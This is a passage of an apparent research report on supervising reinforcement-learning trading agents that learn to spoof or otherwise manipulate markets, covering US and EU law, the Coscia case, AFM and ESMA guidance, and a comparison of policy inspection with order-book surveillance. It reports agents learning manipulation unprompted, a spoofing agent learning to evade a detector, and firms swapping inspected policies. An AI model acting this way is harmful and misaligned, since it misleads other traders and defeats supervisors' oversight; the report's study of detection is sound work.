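This is close to the easiest possible test, because the same model produced the fraudulent trades and detected them, and the innocent traders behaved very differently from the manipulator. A large investor who buys for several weeks and then sells through the most liquid exchange to reduce costs would be much harder to distinguish from a manipulator. Fratrič and colleagues recognise that a model of fraud whose trading resembles everyone's would cause too many false alarms, and they recommend testing it on many kinds of lawful trader.

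The method could also use policies that agents learned in simulations. For example, a supervisor could calculate the best policy in Cartea and colleagues' model for each of a range of inventory aversions, and check whether any of these policies matches a market maker's orders. The supervisor would need data with account identities, since the policy depends on inventory. No published study seems to have tried this with a learned manipulative policy. Most of a market maker's orders would probably match an honest policy almost as well as a manipulative one, so the comparison should give extra weight to states where the two policies choose different actions.

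## What supervisors can obtain and what they must prove

Even a reliable match between an agent's orders and a manipulative policy does not establish an offence. The law may require proof of somebody's intent, or only of the orders' effects. American rules depend more on intent than European ones, which matters when a program has learned its routine by itself.

### Three legal definitions

Since Congress amended it in 2010, the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs US futures markets, has defined spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". Under 2013 guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), recklessness is not enough to meet the intent requirement. A prosecutor does not have to show that the price moved.

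The Securities Exchange Act, which covers shares, has no separate definition of spoofing. Section 9(a)(2) prohibits a series of transactions that moves a price, or creates real or apparent active trading, for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also use the general ban on securities fraud, which requires proof of intent to deceive or, in most courts, serious recklessness.

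Article 12 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation begins with the effect of the conduct instead.

| Rule | Conduct | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US Commodity Exchange Act | A bid or offer | Intent to cancel it before execution |
| US Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions that moves the price or makes trading look active | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
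| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12(1)(a) | An order, trade or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, misleading signals, or fixes the price at an artificial level | None stated |

A trader can escape the European definition of manipulation by showing legitimate reasons for the conduct, provided it also conforms to a market practice that a supervisor has formally accepted. Article 12 separately covers any behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. This would include the ordinary but loss-making trades in Shearer and Rauterberg's simulation.

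The manipulative sequence of Cartea and colleagues fits the European definition more easily than the American definition of spoofing. If the market maker gains when its large order fills, it has no reason to want the order cancelled, so the American definition does not fit. If it would rather avoid a fill, the American definition fits better, although in the model the order expires without being cancelled. The European definition can cover both cases, because the large order is likely to mislead other traders either way.

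This advantage is limited to administrative penalties such as fines. EU law requires member states to make market manipulation a crime only when it is serious and intentional, so a European prosecutor who wants a prison sentence generally also has to prove intent.

### How prosecutors proved intent from a program

*United States v. Coscia* produced the first criminal conviction under the 2010 ban on spoofing. In 2011, Michael Coscia traded futures with two programs he had commissioned, which placed a small order on one side of the order book and large orders on the other. The programs cancelled the large orders after a fixed time (usually milliseconds), when part of a large order filled, or when the small order had filled completely. They then repeated the cycle in the opposite direction. Coscia made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks.

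The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". The trading record supported this. On CME Group's exchanges, about 36% of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the verdict two years later. He had argued that lawful orders can also contain instructions to cancel. The court replied that traders design those orders to execute under certain conditions, whereas he had designed his to avoid execution.

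Most of this evidence would be missing for an agent that learned to spoof by itself:

| Evidence | Coscia | A learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A request for orders that act as decoys | A request for profit |
| Program design | Written rules for cancelling the large orders | A reward and a set of ordinary actions |
| Trading record | Small orders fill far more often than large ones | Possibly the same pattern |

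A learning agent's trading record could be as one-sided as Coscia's, but his confirmed a plan that other evidence had already tied to him. The agent's record shows only what its policy does. The fill-preference test could partly replace the written cancellation rules as evidence of an order's purpose. A court would still have to decide whether a preference in the agent's value function is evidence of a person's intentions, and no court seems to have ruled on this.

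### When nobody intended the manipulation

The argument that intent-based law may fail starts from this missing evidence. A prosecutor has to find a person with the required intention. If the developers wanted a profit but did not know how the agent would earn it, they lacked that intention. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be guilty even if its policy favours unfilled orders. In that case nobody has committed the offence, even if the orders repeatedly misled other traders.

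Prosecuting the company may not solve the problem. American companies are criminally liable for what their employees do at work for the company's benefit, but normally only if an employee had the required intent.

Azzutti's (2024) dissertation on EU law, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, distinguishes four situations by the degree of human involvement. An AI system can be the victim of manipulation, cause it as a traditional kind of unintended consequence, be deliberately misused by a person to manipulate, or manipulate autonomously. Coscia's programs were simpler than most AI systems, but his case resembles deliberate misuse. Byrd's unconstrained agent falls under autonomous manipulation.

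According to Azzutti, the legal concepts of causation, foreseeability, negligence and intent are hard to apply to learning trading agents. Foreseeability is probably the easiest to establish today, because several published experiments describe agents that learned to manipulate, and the Dutch market supervisor warned firms about the risk in 2023. A firm that now trains an agent for profit, in a simulation where other traders base their trades on the order book, can hardly claim that spoofing was unforeseeable.

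The developers' knowledge can also change while the agent is trading. Suppose a firm's surveillance system flags an agent 200 times in its first month, and a compliance officer confirms that the agent places large orders that mislead other traders and almost never fill. If the firm then leaves the policy running, it can no longer claim ignorance. The argument is therefore strongest for the period before anyone has looked closely at the agent.

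Firms also have an incentive not to inspect their agents' policies, because finding a manipulative sequence creates evidence that they knew about it. A firm that never inspects the policy can more easily say that it didn't know. A legal duty to test the agent reduces that advantage.

Azzutti proposes a definition of manipulation based on harm, and stronger criminal and administrative liability. Article 12 already covers misleading effects without requiring intent, so the change might matter more for criminal law than for fines. Harm can be hard to identify, since even traders who read the order book usually gained from Gu and colleagues' baseline spoofer. If the definition required losses to particular traders, an agent that placed a false order every time it arrived in the market might therefore not count as manipulative.

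In *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime*, Azzutti also recommends giving more central enforcement powers to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national supervisors, and using "bounty-hunters" as a market-based form of enforcement. Central powers would help most with manipulation that crosses markets, where each national supervisor may see only part of the trading.

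### Why the firm remains answerable

The main reply is that a firm is responsible for its trading however it makes its decisions. In its April 2026 factsheet *AI in Capital Markets*, the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) acknowledges that self-learning models can manipulate unintentionally, but insists that market participants remain accountable for them. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), even when an investment firm uses another company's algorithm, it remains fully and solely responsible for complying with the EU rules on algorithmic trading.

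This reply settles who is answerable, but not what a supervisor has to prove. It works well under Article 12, because the supervisor can attribute the misleading orders to the firm that sent them. It leaves the question of intent open under the American definition of spoofing.

Supervisors can avoid that question by penalising poor controls instead of manipulation. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent a large number of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The following year, the SEC imposed a $12 million penalty for inadequate risk controls, without having to show that anyone had wanted those orders.

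The same approach could be used against a firm whose agent manipulates the market by accident. But because the offence is having inadequate controls, a firm that tested its agent carefully and still missed the manipulation might have a good defence, depending on how much testing the law requires.

### What EU firms have to test

The EU rules for algorithmic trading come from MiFID II, its main law on investment services, and from a more detailed regulation known as RTS 6. The provisions that matter most for a learning agent are:

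- **Article 2:** Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work.
- **Article 5:** Testing must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner.
- **Article 7:** The firm must carry out these tests in an environment separate from live trading.
- **Article 9:** Every year, the firm must assess and validate its algorithms, strategies and controls, and write a validation report.
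- **Article 13:** The firm must have an automated surveillance system to detect market manipulation.

Article 10 also requires a stress test in which the firm's systems process twice the volume of messages or trades of the previous six months. The test shows whether the systems can cope with a busy market, but a spoofing agent could easily pass it. The required limits on order prices, values and volumes can stop an absurdly large order, but a false order of 40 shares would usually be well within them.

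Article 5 is more relevant, but its wording makes it unclear whether profitable spoofing counts as unintended behaviour when the firm's only stated aim is profit. The firm could remove the doubt by writing down in advance what the agent must not do. For example, it could forbid the manipulative sequence and then test the policy for it.

The Dutch supervisor AFM observes in its 2023 report *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* that it may be impossible to work out in advance how a complex model will trade, so the model can be assessed only by its output. The firm might then need to test many scenarios in a market realistic enough to include the algorithm's effect on other algorithms. A replay of recorded prices does not meet this requirement, because nobody in it reacts to the agent's orders.

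The firms in that study said they expected their surveillance systems to catch any misconduct immediately. AFM replied that surveillance after the event does not relieve a firm of its duty to make sure beforehand that the algorithm behaves properly. That duty therefore extends to the policy, even if the firm can examine the policy only through its output.

### What ESMA added in 2026

ESMA published its briefing on 26 February 2026 to make national supervision more consistent. The briefing is not binding, and supervisors do not have to explain departures from it. ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so it applies the existing duties to learning systems.

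One of these duties is to retest an algorithm after a material change. In 2023 the AFM asked whether a retrained model becomes a new algorithm. ESMA avoids that question by asking whether a change may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance. It lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider a new test, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change.

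This is hardest to apply to an agent that keeps learning while it trades. If an agent updated its estimates after every step on a live exchange, as Byrd's did in training, any update could change its preferred action in some state. A firm could keep the policy fixed between tests and release a new version only after testing it, though RTS 6 does not seem to require this explicitly. Otherwise, the policy in use may no longer be the one that passed the test.

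The briefing also calls for algorithms to be explainable and for firms to be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. ESMA bases this on the duty of compliance staff to have a general understanding of the algorithms, but does not specify how accurate an explanation must be. If a supervisor accepted a readable surrogate, such as one of Portelli's decision trees, without asking about its fidelity, they would learn little about rare orders.

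The annual assessment must cover RTS 6 article by article. The firm's risk management function is primarily responsible for it, and senior management must approve it. ESMA expects supervisors to check how firms have taken their use of AI into account. This makes it harder for managers to claim they knew nothing about a learning agent, but the supervisor receives only the firm's account of the agent, not the agent itself.

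The EU's AI Act adds little here. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, and ESMA notes that these do not currently include AI-based algorithmic trading. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year, so this could change.

### Whether a request can reach the policy

Under Article 17 of MiFID II, European supervisors can require a firm to describe its strategies and disclose its trading limits and details of its tests, in addition to the annual report, and can request further information about its algorithms and systems at any time. In a manipulation inquiry, the Market Abuse Regulation gives them access to documents and data in any form.

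These powers seem broad enough to cover a trained network, the code for its reward and the logs of its training. But the right to request a file is useful only if the firm has kept it:

| Material | What the firm has to keep or produce |
|---|---|
| Orders, cancellations and trades | High-frequency firms must keep a time-stamped record |
| Annual validation | A report is compulsory |
| Material changes | The firm must record, approve and time-stamp them |
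| Current policy | No specific duty, but the firm has it as long as it uses it |
| Earlier versions of the policy | No specific duty to keep every version |
| Reward and training logs | No specific duty |

The last two rows matter because investigations start late. If a firm retrains its agent every night and a supervisor asks about a suspicious trade six months later, the policy that made the trade may be about 125 versions old. The current version could be free of manipulation even if the old one was not, or the reverse. The firm's record of changes may show that it retrained the agent, but not which action the old policy would have chosen in a given state.

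Supervisors can at least find out which algorithm to ask about. AFM notes that firms must identify the algorithm behind each transaction they report, which helps supervisors trace suspicious trading to its source. But if a retrained agent keeps its old identifier, that identifier covers more than one policy.

To reproduce the agent's decisions, a supervisor needs both the saved network and the program that turns market data into the network's inputs. The models in the AFM's 2023 study often had hundreds or thousands of inputs. The supervisor may find it more practical to run a sealed copy of the agent, including both parts, in a test market.

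If the agent comes from an outside supplier, the trading firm may not have the files. ESMA expects the contract to let the firm review data, test documents and records, and suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. ESMA does not specifically require the supplier to hand over the trained model or its reward, so a firm would be wise to include a right to both in the contract.

### The American dispute over source code

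In 2015, the CFTC proposed much more direct access. Its Regulation Automated Trading would have required certain trading firms to keep their source code available for inspection by the CFTC and the Department of Justice without a subpoena (a formal legal demand for evidence). Firms objected that their code was a valuable trade secret. A revised proposal in 2016 would have required the commissioners to approve each request made without a subpoena.

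Neither version became law. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted general principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. It can still demand evidence in an investigation, but it does not have the routine access to trading code that it had proposed.

Source code would have been a poor substitute for a learning agent's policy anyway. Byrd's honest and spoofing learners could share nearly all their code, because their designs differed mainly in which actions were available. The trained values in their tables determined when each agent took those actions. A rule for learning agents would have to cover these values as well as the code that produced them.

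In securities markets, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to maintain risk controls and review them every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The review resembles the annual assessment under RTS 6, but focuses on financial and regulatory risk controls instead of the design of each algorithm. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, also requires the people primarily responsible for designing algorithmic strategies in shares to register as securities traders. Investigators therefore know whom to ask about an agent, even if that person never instructed it to manipulate the market.

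### What the Dutch supervisor found

The AFM has published the most detailed account of what is inside trading algorithms. In 2022 it surveyed and interviewed several Dutch high-frequency trading firms, most of which make markets or exploit small price differences between related assets. The firms used machine learning in 80 to 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures.

Almost all of this was supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples to predict a price. A program written by people then decides what to do with the prediction, so the model cannot invent a new trading routine. AFM found no reinforcement learning at these firms, although some said they might use it soon. It stressed that the sample did not represent high-frequency trading in general and expected that traders elsewhere were already using reinforcement learning.

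The firms and the supervisor agreed that the risk would be substantial if someone applied reinforcement learning naively. Based partly on discussions with academics, AFM considered it likely that such an agent would learn to manipulate the market if other algorithms could be manipulated and the agent could profit from it. Its report also cites a 2020 simulation by Takanobu Mizuta, in which a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly selects and varies the most successful strategies, arrived at a manipulative strategy that its builder had not intended.

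AFM also warned that a firm might not notice for some time that false orders were misleading its algorithm, because the firms' models relied heavily on the state of the order book, including volume imbalance, and could combine one such input with others in many ways. This reliance on the order book makes it more realistic to simulate traders who respond to spoofing, although the study did not measure how strongly the firms' algorithms would respond.

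Most firms were not worried about explaining their models. They argued that a supervisor should judge any algorithm by its orders, trades and cancellations, however it arrives at them. This argument has some force for a rule based on effects, such as Article 12. AFM answered that when an algorithm seems to disrupt the market, somebody has to explain its behaviour before anyone can tell whether the trading was legitimate.

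The AFM did take up part of the firms' idea. It suggested standardised test environments in which supervisors could see how a model's output changes with circumstances, and quoted a similar proposal by Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey for adversarial stress tests of trading models. Supervisors could run such a test on a sealed copy of an agent, so the firm could keep its code secret.

### Present use and supervision

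Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026) summarises newer Dutch figures from an AFM analysis of 323 institutions, including fund managers, proprietary traders and trading platforms. Of these, 53% used AI or planned to within a year, with larger fund managers and proprietary traders in the lead. These figures do not show how common learning agents have become, because the summary gives no separate figure for reinforcement learning and "AI" can include anything from a language model that summarises reports to an agent that places orders.

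In *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), published on 1 April, the AFM announced that it would request the annual validation reports of a number of firms and banks in the third quarter. It expects algorithms to be explainable and auditable and not to act unintentionally. The notice does not mention requesting trained models, rewards or training logs.

It also reduces what firms have to report between these requests. They now notify AFM only when they start or stop algorithmic trading on a Dutch trading venue. A firm that already does so could apparently replace a price-prediction model with a reinforcement learning agent without notifying AFM, although it would still have to test the agent and cover it in the next annual assessment.

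In its April factsheet, the AFM promises closer scrutiny of opaque systems and stronger supervisory expertise, but does not commit to examining policies directly. No supervisor in the EU or the United States seems to have said publicly that it inspects the learned policies of trading agents, though one may have inspected them in a confidential investigation.

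## Policy inspection and order-book surveillance compared

A supervisor who inspects learned policies would still need order-book surveillance, because neither method covers every trader and every market condition. The table compares the two methods for an agent that has learned its own trading routine.

| | Policy inspection | Order-book surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the agent trades, and again after changes | During or after trading |
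| Access | A copy of the agent, or permission to query or run it | Order records, usually with account identities |
| Coverage of firms | Firms that provide their agents | Everyone who trades on the exchange |
| Evidence of purpose | What the agent would do in other conditions, and sometimes its estimated value of a fill | A pattern of orders that suggests a purpose |
| Cost | High for each neural policy, and repeated after retraining | Low for each order, but many alerts to review |
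| False alarms | Few in number, but some concern states that may never arise | Many, because most trading is innocent |

### Timing, coverage and purpose

An inspector can find a manipulative sequence before the agent has placed any real orders. A surveillance alert comes later, usually after the agent has completed the sequence at least once. If an agent places 23 manipulative orders a day and investigators need a month to confirm the pattern, the agent will have placed nearly 500 by then. However, the inspector has to predict how other traders will respond, which investigators using surveillance can see in the order record.

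Surveillance covers far more traders than policy inspection does. Fabre and Challet scored tens of millions of orders on Coinbase without any trader's cooperation. They describe this type of exchange as lacking market surveillance. An exchange's record also includes orders from people who trade by hand and from firms that haven't disclosed a learning agent. Inspectors can examine only the agents that firms volunteer or that a supervisor has the legal power to request.

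*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) argues that regulators should judge sellers' pricing algorithms only from observable data, without looking inside them, which protects trade secrets and leaves firms free to innovate. The regulator would test whether a seller could have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. If the possible gain (the "swap regret") shrinks towards zero as the algorithm learns, the regulator would treat the algorithm as competitive.

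In the experiments of *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), a regulator using this approach could fail to detect prices above the competitive level if it knew very little about a seller's costs. A market supervisor has a similar problem when it doesn't know a trader's inventory aversion or holdings in other markets. If those holdings are among a trading agent's inputs, an inspector can test whether they affect its orders.

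Inspection provides better evidence of purpose. Fabre and Challet's method shows that an order could have helped a spoofer, but not that its owner wanted it to. An inspector with the agent's value function can also apply the fill-preference test, which checks whether the agent preferred the order to be filled. According to García Arenas, supervisors can outlaw spoofing on securities exchanges without showing such a preference. Inspection has the greatest advantage under the American futures rules, which require intent to cancel.

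### False alarms

Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 episodes, each a short series of orders from one account. It finds 90% of the manipulative episodes and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. Inspectors examine 200 policies, find 80% of the manipulative ones and wrongly flag 5% of the innocent ones. With invented numbers of manipulative cases, the results are:

| | Surveillance | Inspection |
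|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 1,000,000 episodes | 200 policies |
| Manipulative cases | 100 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 8 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9.5 |
| All flags | 10,089 | 17.5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 46% |

The detector has lower error rates than the inspectors, but more than 99% of its alerts are false because only one episode in 10,000 is manipulative, compared with one policy in 20. The inspectors are right about 46% of the policies they flag. To match that, the detector could flag only about one innocent episode in 9,400.

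These percentages don't show that inspection is the better method, because a policy can produce thousands of episodes. Suppose each of the 200 policies produces 5,000 episodes, and each manipulative policy produces 10 of the 100 manipulative episodes. The 17.5 flagged policies then produce 87,500 episodes, of which 80, or about 0.1%, are manipulative. That is worse than the detector's 0.9%.

Order-book surveillance looks worse when its results are counted by policy. An innocent policy causes an average of 50 false alerts, while a manipulative one causes about 59 alerts, 9 of them correct. If the detector's errors are independent, these totals typically vary by about 7 in either direction, so the two groups overlap. A supervisor who investigated every policy with at least 62 alerts would catch about a third of the manipulative policies and would also investigate 5 or 6% of the innocent ones.

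The methods also count different things as manipulation. An inspector can correctly flag a policy for what it would do in a state that has not yet occurred, even if it has no manipulative episodes on record. An inspector's mistake may also last longer, because an inspector who clears a manipulative policy may not look at it again for a year, while a surveillance detector that misses one episode may catch the same policy the next day.

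The staff time required depends on the number of alerts or policies to review. If a first look at an alert takes 15 minutes, the 10,089 alerts take about 2,500 hours. If inspecting a neural policy takes 40 hours, 200 policies take 8,000 hours, and monthly retraining could raise this to 96,000 hours a year. A program can check a policy table in seconds, so a supervisor's budget depends heavily on how many agents use neural networks and how often firms retrain them.

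False alarms may also be concentrated among certain traders. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that a learned detector caught strategies that hand-written rules missed, but it also flagged 15% of a legitimate large market maker's sessions. A detector's average false-alarm rate can therefore be low even if it often wrongly flags the firms that quote the most.

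### Cases that separate the methods

Two policies can place identical orders for months and still differ in rare market states. Suppose both trade honestly when at least 500 shares are waiting at the best prices, but when fewer are waiting, one places large orders on the opposite side from the trade it is trying to make. In a month when the book never gets that thin, their order records are the same, so even a perfect detector using those records can't tell them apart.

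An inspector with a policy table would find the difference. With a neural network, the inspector would have to query thin order books deliberately. If thin books make up one in 100,000 of the states the inspector samples from, 3,000 random queries have only a 3% chance of including one. Even a high-fidelity surrogate could miss the difference.

An inspection result can become outdated if the agent keeps learning. In Cartea and colleagues' simulation of Cisco's order book, two market makers each started with 4 shares. The less averse one completed an average of 8.7 manipulative sequences in 50 half-second steps with the policy it had learned alone, and 14.9 after it had continued learning alongside the other.

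The researchers treated learning as finished when neither strategy had changed for 100,000 steps, or just over two trading days at that speed. An inspector could require similar stability before approving a policy, but a change in the market could alter the policy again. Surveillance avoids this problem because the latest orders always come from the policy currently in use.

But learning can also cause false alarms in surveillance. Suppose an honest agent always has shares to sell, chooses among the seven actions in Cartea and colleagues' model, and explores by picking one at random in 10% of steps. Exploration makes it place a large buy order in about 1.4% of steps, and its usual sell order nearly always follows. A trading day of half-second steps would then contain roughly 600 sequences that look like manipulation.

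The agent's value estimates would show that it prefers to sell immediately. This evidence might not excuse the firm under the European definition of manipulation, since a randomly chosen large order can still mislead other traders.

Suppose one agent places large buy orders and never sells, while another sells whenever buy orders outweigh sell orders in the book. Neither policy contains a manipulative sequence, so an inspector who examined them separately would clear both. But if a firm trains the agents on their joint profit, they may learn to divide such a sequence between them. Surveillance could reveal this if the supervisor knew that both accounts belonged to the same firm.

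Cartea and colleagues' experiment is not an example of this, because both of their market makers already manipulated the book when trading alone.

To find such combinations, an inspector has to run the agents in the same test market. A firm can't do this with its rivals' agents, but a supervisor with sealed copies from several firms could. Two hundred policies form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, so the supervisor would need a way to choose which combinations to test.

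García Arenas notes that a manipulative sequence can span more than one order book. If traders watch the books of two exchanges, an agent could place a large buy order for a share on one, sell the share on the other, and then cancel the buy order. The first exchange's record would show a cancelled order with no matching sale, and the second's would show an ordinary sale.

When manipulation spans two exchanges, surveillance requires combined records with matching account identities and accurate clocks. The spoofing cycle in the British case took 0.6 seconds, so a one-second difference between the exchanges' clocks could reverse the apparent order of events. An inspector avoids this problem if a single policy controls trading on both exchanges. If the firm uses a separate program for each, the inspector needs both programs and any information they share.

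A firm could submit a policy that does not manipulate the market for inspection and trade with a different one. Even a flawless inspection of the submitted policy would not reveal the substitution. The supervisor could compare a digital fingerprint of the submitted file with one from the firm's trading system, but a match would not prove that the file produced the orders.

A better test is to feed the inputs recorded during live trading into the submitted policy and compare its actions with the orders the firm actually sent. If the policy always chooses the same action in the same state, every mismatch needs an explanation. Small timing differences could cause some mismatches even if the firm did nothing wrong. If the live policy made one decision a second and differed in 0.1% of them, there would be about 23 mismatches in a 6.5-hour trading day.

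If the submitted policy is random, checking whether the live agent follows it requires a statistical comparison. Suppose the submitted policy places a large order 10% of the time in a certain state, but the live agent does so in 120 of 1,000 visits. The difference is about twice the standard error, which is enough to justify collecting more data but not to prove that the live agent is running a different policy.

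This test requires the firm to log its agent's inputs, including its inventory, and a dishonest firm might falsify the log. The supervisor can check the logged inventory against trades and the logged book state against the exchange's data. If the submitted and live policies differ only when the book is thin, the test cannot detect the difference until that happens.

### Using each method to direct the other

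A supervisor can use surveillance to decide which policies to inspect. In the example with 200 policies, about 56 would have at least 55 alerts each, and these 56 would include 7 of the 10 manipulative policies. If inspectors examined only these, they would correctly flag about 6 policies and wrongly flag 2 or 3. About 70% of their flags would be correct, compared with 46% if they inspected every policy.

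A supervisor who inspected only the policies with the most alerts would do less than a third of the work but miss about 4 manipulative policies instead of 2. Policies that manipulate rarely, or in ways the detector doesn't recognise, are the most likely to be missed. The supervisor should therefore also inspect a random selection of policies with fewer alerts.

An inspector can also use the order record to choose which states to query. Zeng and colleagues measure how often each policy visits different states when it trades, as part of their audit of trading policies. An inspector could start with the states recorded just before each alert, then vary the inventory and the order book around them. States the agent has never visited need separate queries because the record contains no information about them.

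Across a whole market, supervisors could monitor the microprice as well as fill probabilities, because García Arenas expects manipulation to make the microprice more volatile. The microprice is an average of the best bid and ask prices, weighted by the volumes at those prices so that it lies closer to the ask when more volume is waiting to buy than to sell.

In the example of the trader with 5 shares to sell, the false order for 40 shares raises the microprice from about 101.014 to 101.025, while the ordinary midpoint stays at 101.02. The microprice falls when the trader cancels the order. A supervisor would need to know how volatile the microprice would have been without manipulation, and García Arenas leaves open how to establish this. Running a test market with and without a suspected agent could provide an estimate for that agent, if the simulated traders are realistic.

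Policy inspection can also help surveillance by narrowing the search. Suppose an inspector finds that an agent places a large order against its aim only when it holds 2 shares and the book is sell-heavy. The detector can then look for that sequence only in episodes where those conditions occur. If they occur in 1% of the agent's 5,000 episodes, the detector has to examine only 50, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce an average of 0.5 false alerts instead of 50.

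Manipulative policies found through inspection could also supply better training data for detectors. Researchers could run these policies in a test market to get labelled examples of routines that agents had learned. Byrd recommends that regulators encourage or require firms to use several detectors together. Training some of them on the inspected policies would make the group less dependent on hand-written examples of spoofing.

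At least one detector should be kept out of the agents' training. Byrd cites a 2020 study by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent learned to avoid detection by disguising its activity as market making, while a detector learned to counter this. An agent penalised during training for triggering a detector may likewise learn to evade that detector.

### An experiment to compare them

No published study seems to have applied both methods to the same learned agent. Byrd came closest, but he judged his learning agents by his recogniser's scores, not by their policy tables. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* examines learned policies, but its agents had no way to manipulate prices, so there was no manipulation to detect.

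A direct comparison could work as follows:

1. Researchers train several hundred agents for profit in a simulated market where some traders use the order book. They vary the available actions and the random events during training, so that some agents learn to manipulate and others don't.
2. They run each agent in two versions of the market with the same random events. In one, other traders respond to its waiting orders, and in the other, they ignore them. The researchers label an agent manipulative if it places large orders against its aim and the other traders' responses reliably increase its profit.
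3. One team receives the policies, and another receives the order records with anonymous but consistent account identifiers. Neither team sees the labels, and both have the same number of working hours.
4. Each team lists the agents it considers manipulative. The researchers compare detection rates and false alarms by agent, so both methods use the same unit.
5. They repeat the test with rare market conditions, continued learning, pairs of agents, two exchanges and substituted models.

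The surveillance team should receive one day of records, then five, then twenty, to show how many days of records it needs to match the inspectors. The inspectors should work first with query access and then with the full policy and value function. This would show how much the additional access improves their results, which matters to firms that want to protect their code.

The labels in step 2 would still depend on what the researchers count as manipulation. The market model of Tsaknaki and colleagues partly avoids this problem for pump-and-dump, because its formula shows exactly which round trips profit from the agent's own price impact. Agents trained in the same market with linear impact could serve as innocent controls, because linear impact makes every round trip unprofitable at the paper's parameters.

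In this model, the best pump-and-dump with two trading speeds uses a smaller holding as δ rises. Researchers could therefore increase δ gradually and see at what value each team stops recognising the manipulation. Because the model has no order book, they would still need the other simulation to test spoofing detection.

With 100 manipulative agents, a difference between detection rates of 80% and 90% would be about twice its standard error if the teams' errors were independent. The researchers should also record which agents each team missed. If the inspectors missed 20 of the 100 and the surveillance team missed 10, a supervisor using both methods could miss from 0 to 10, depending on how many agents both teams missed.
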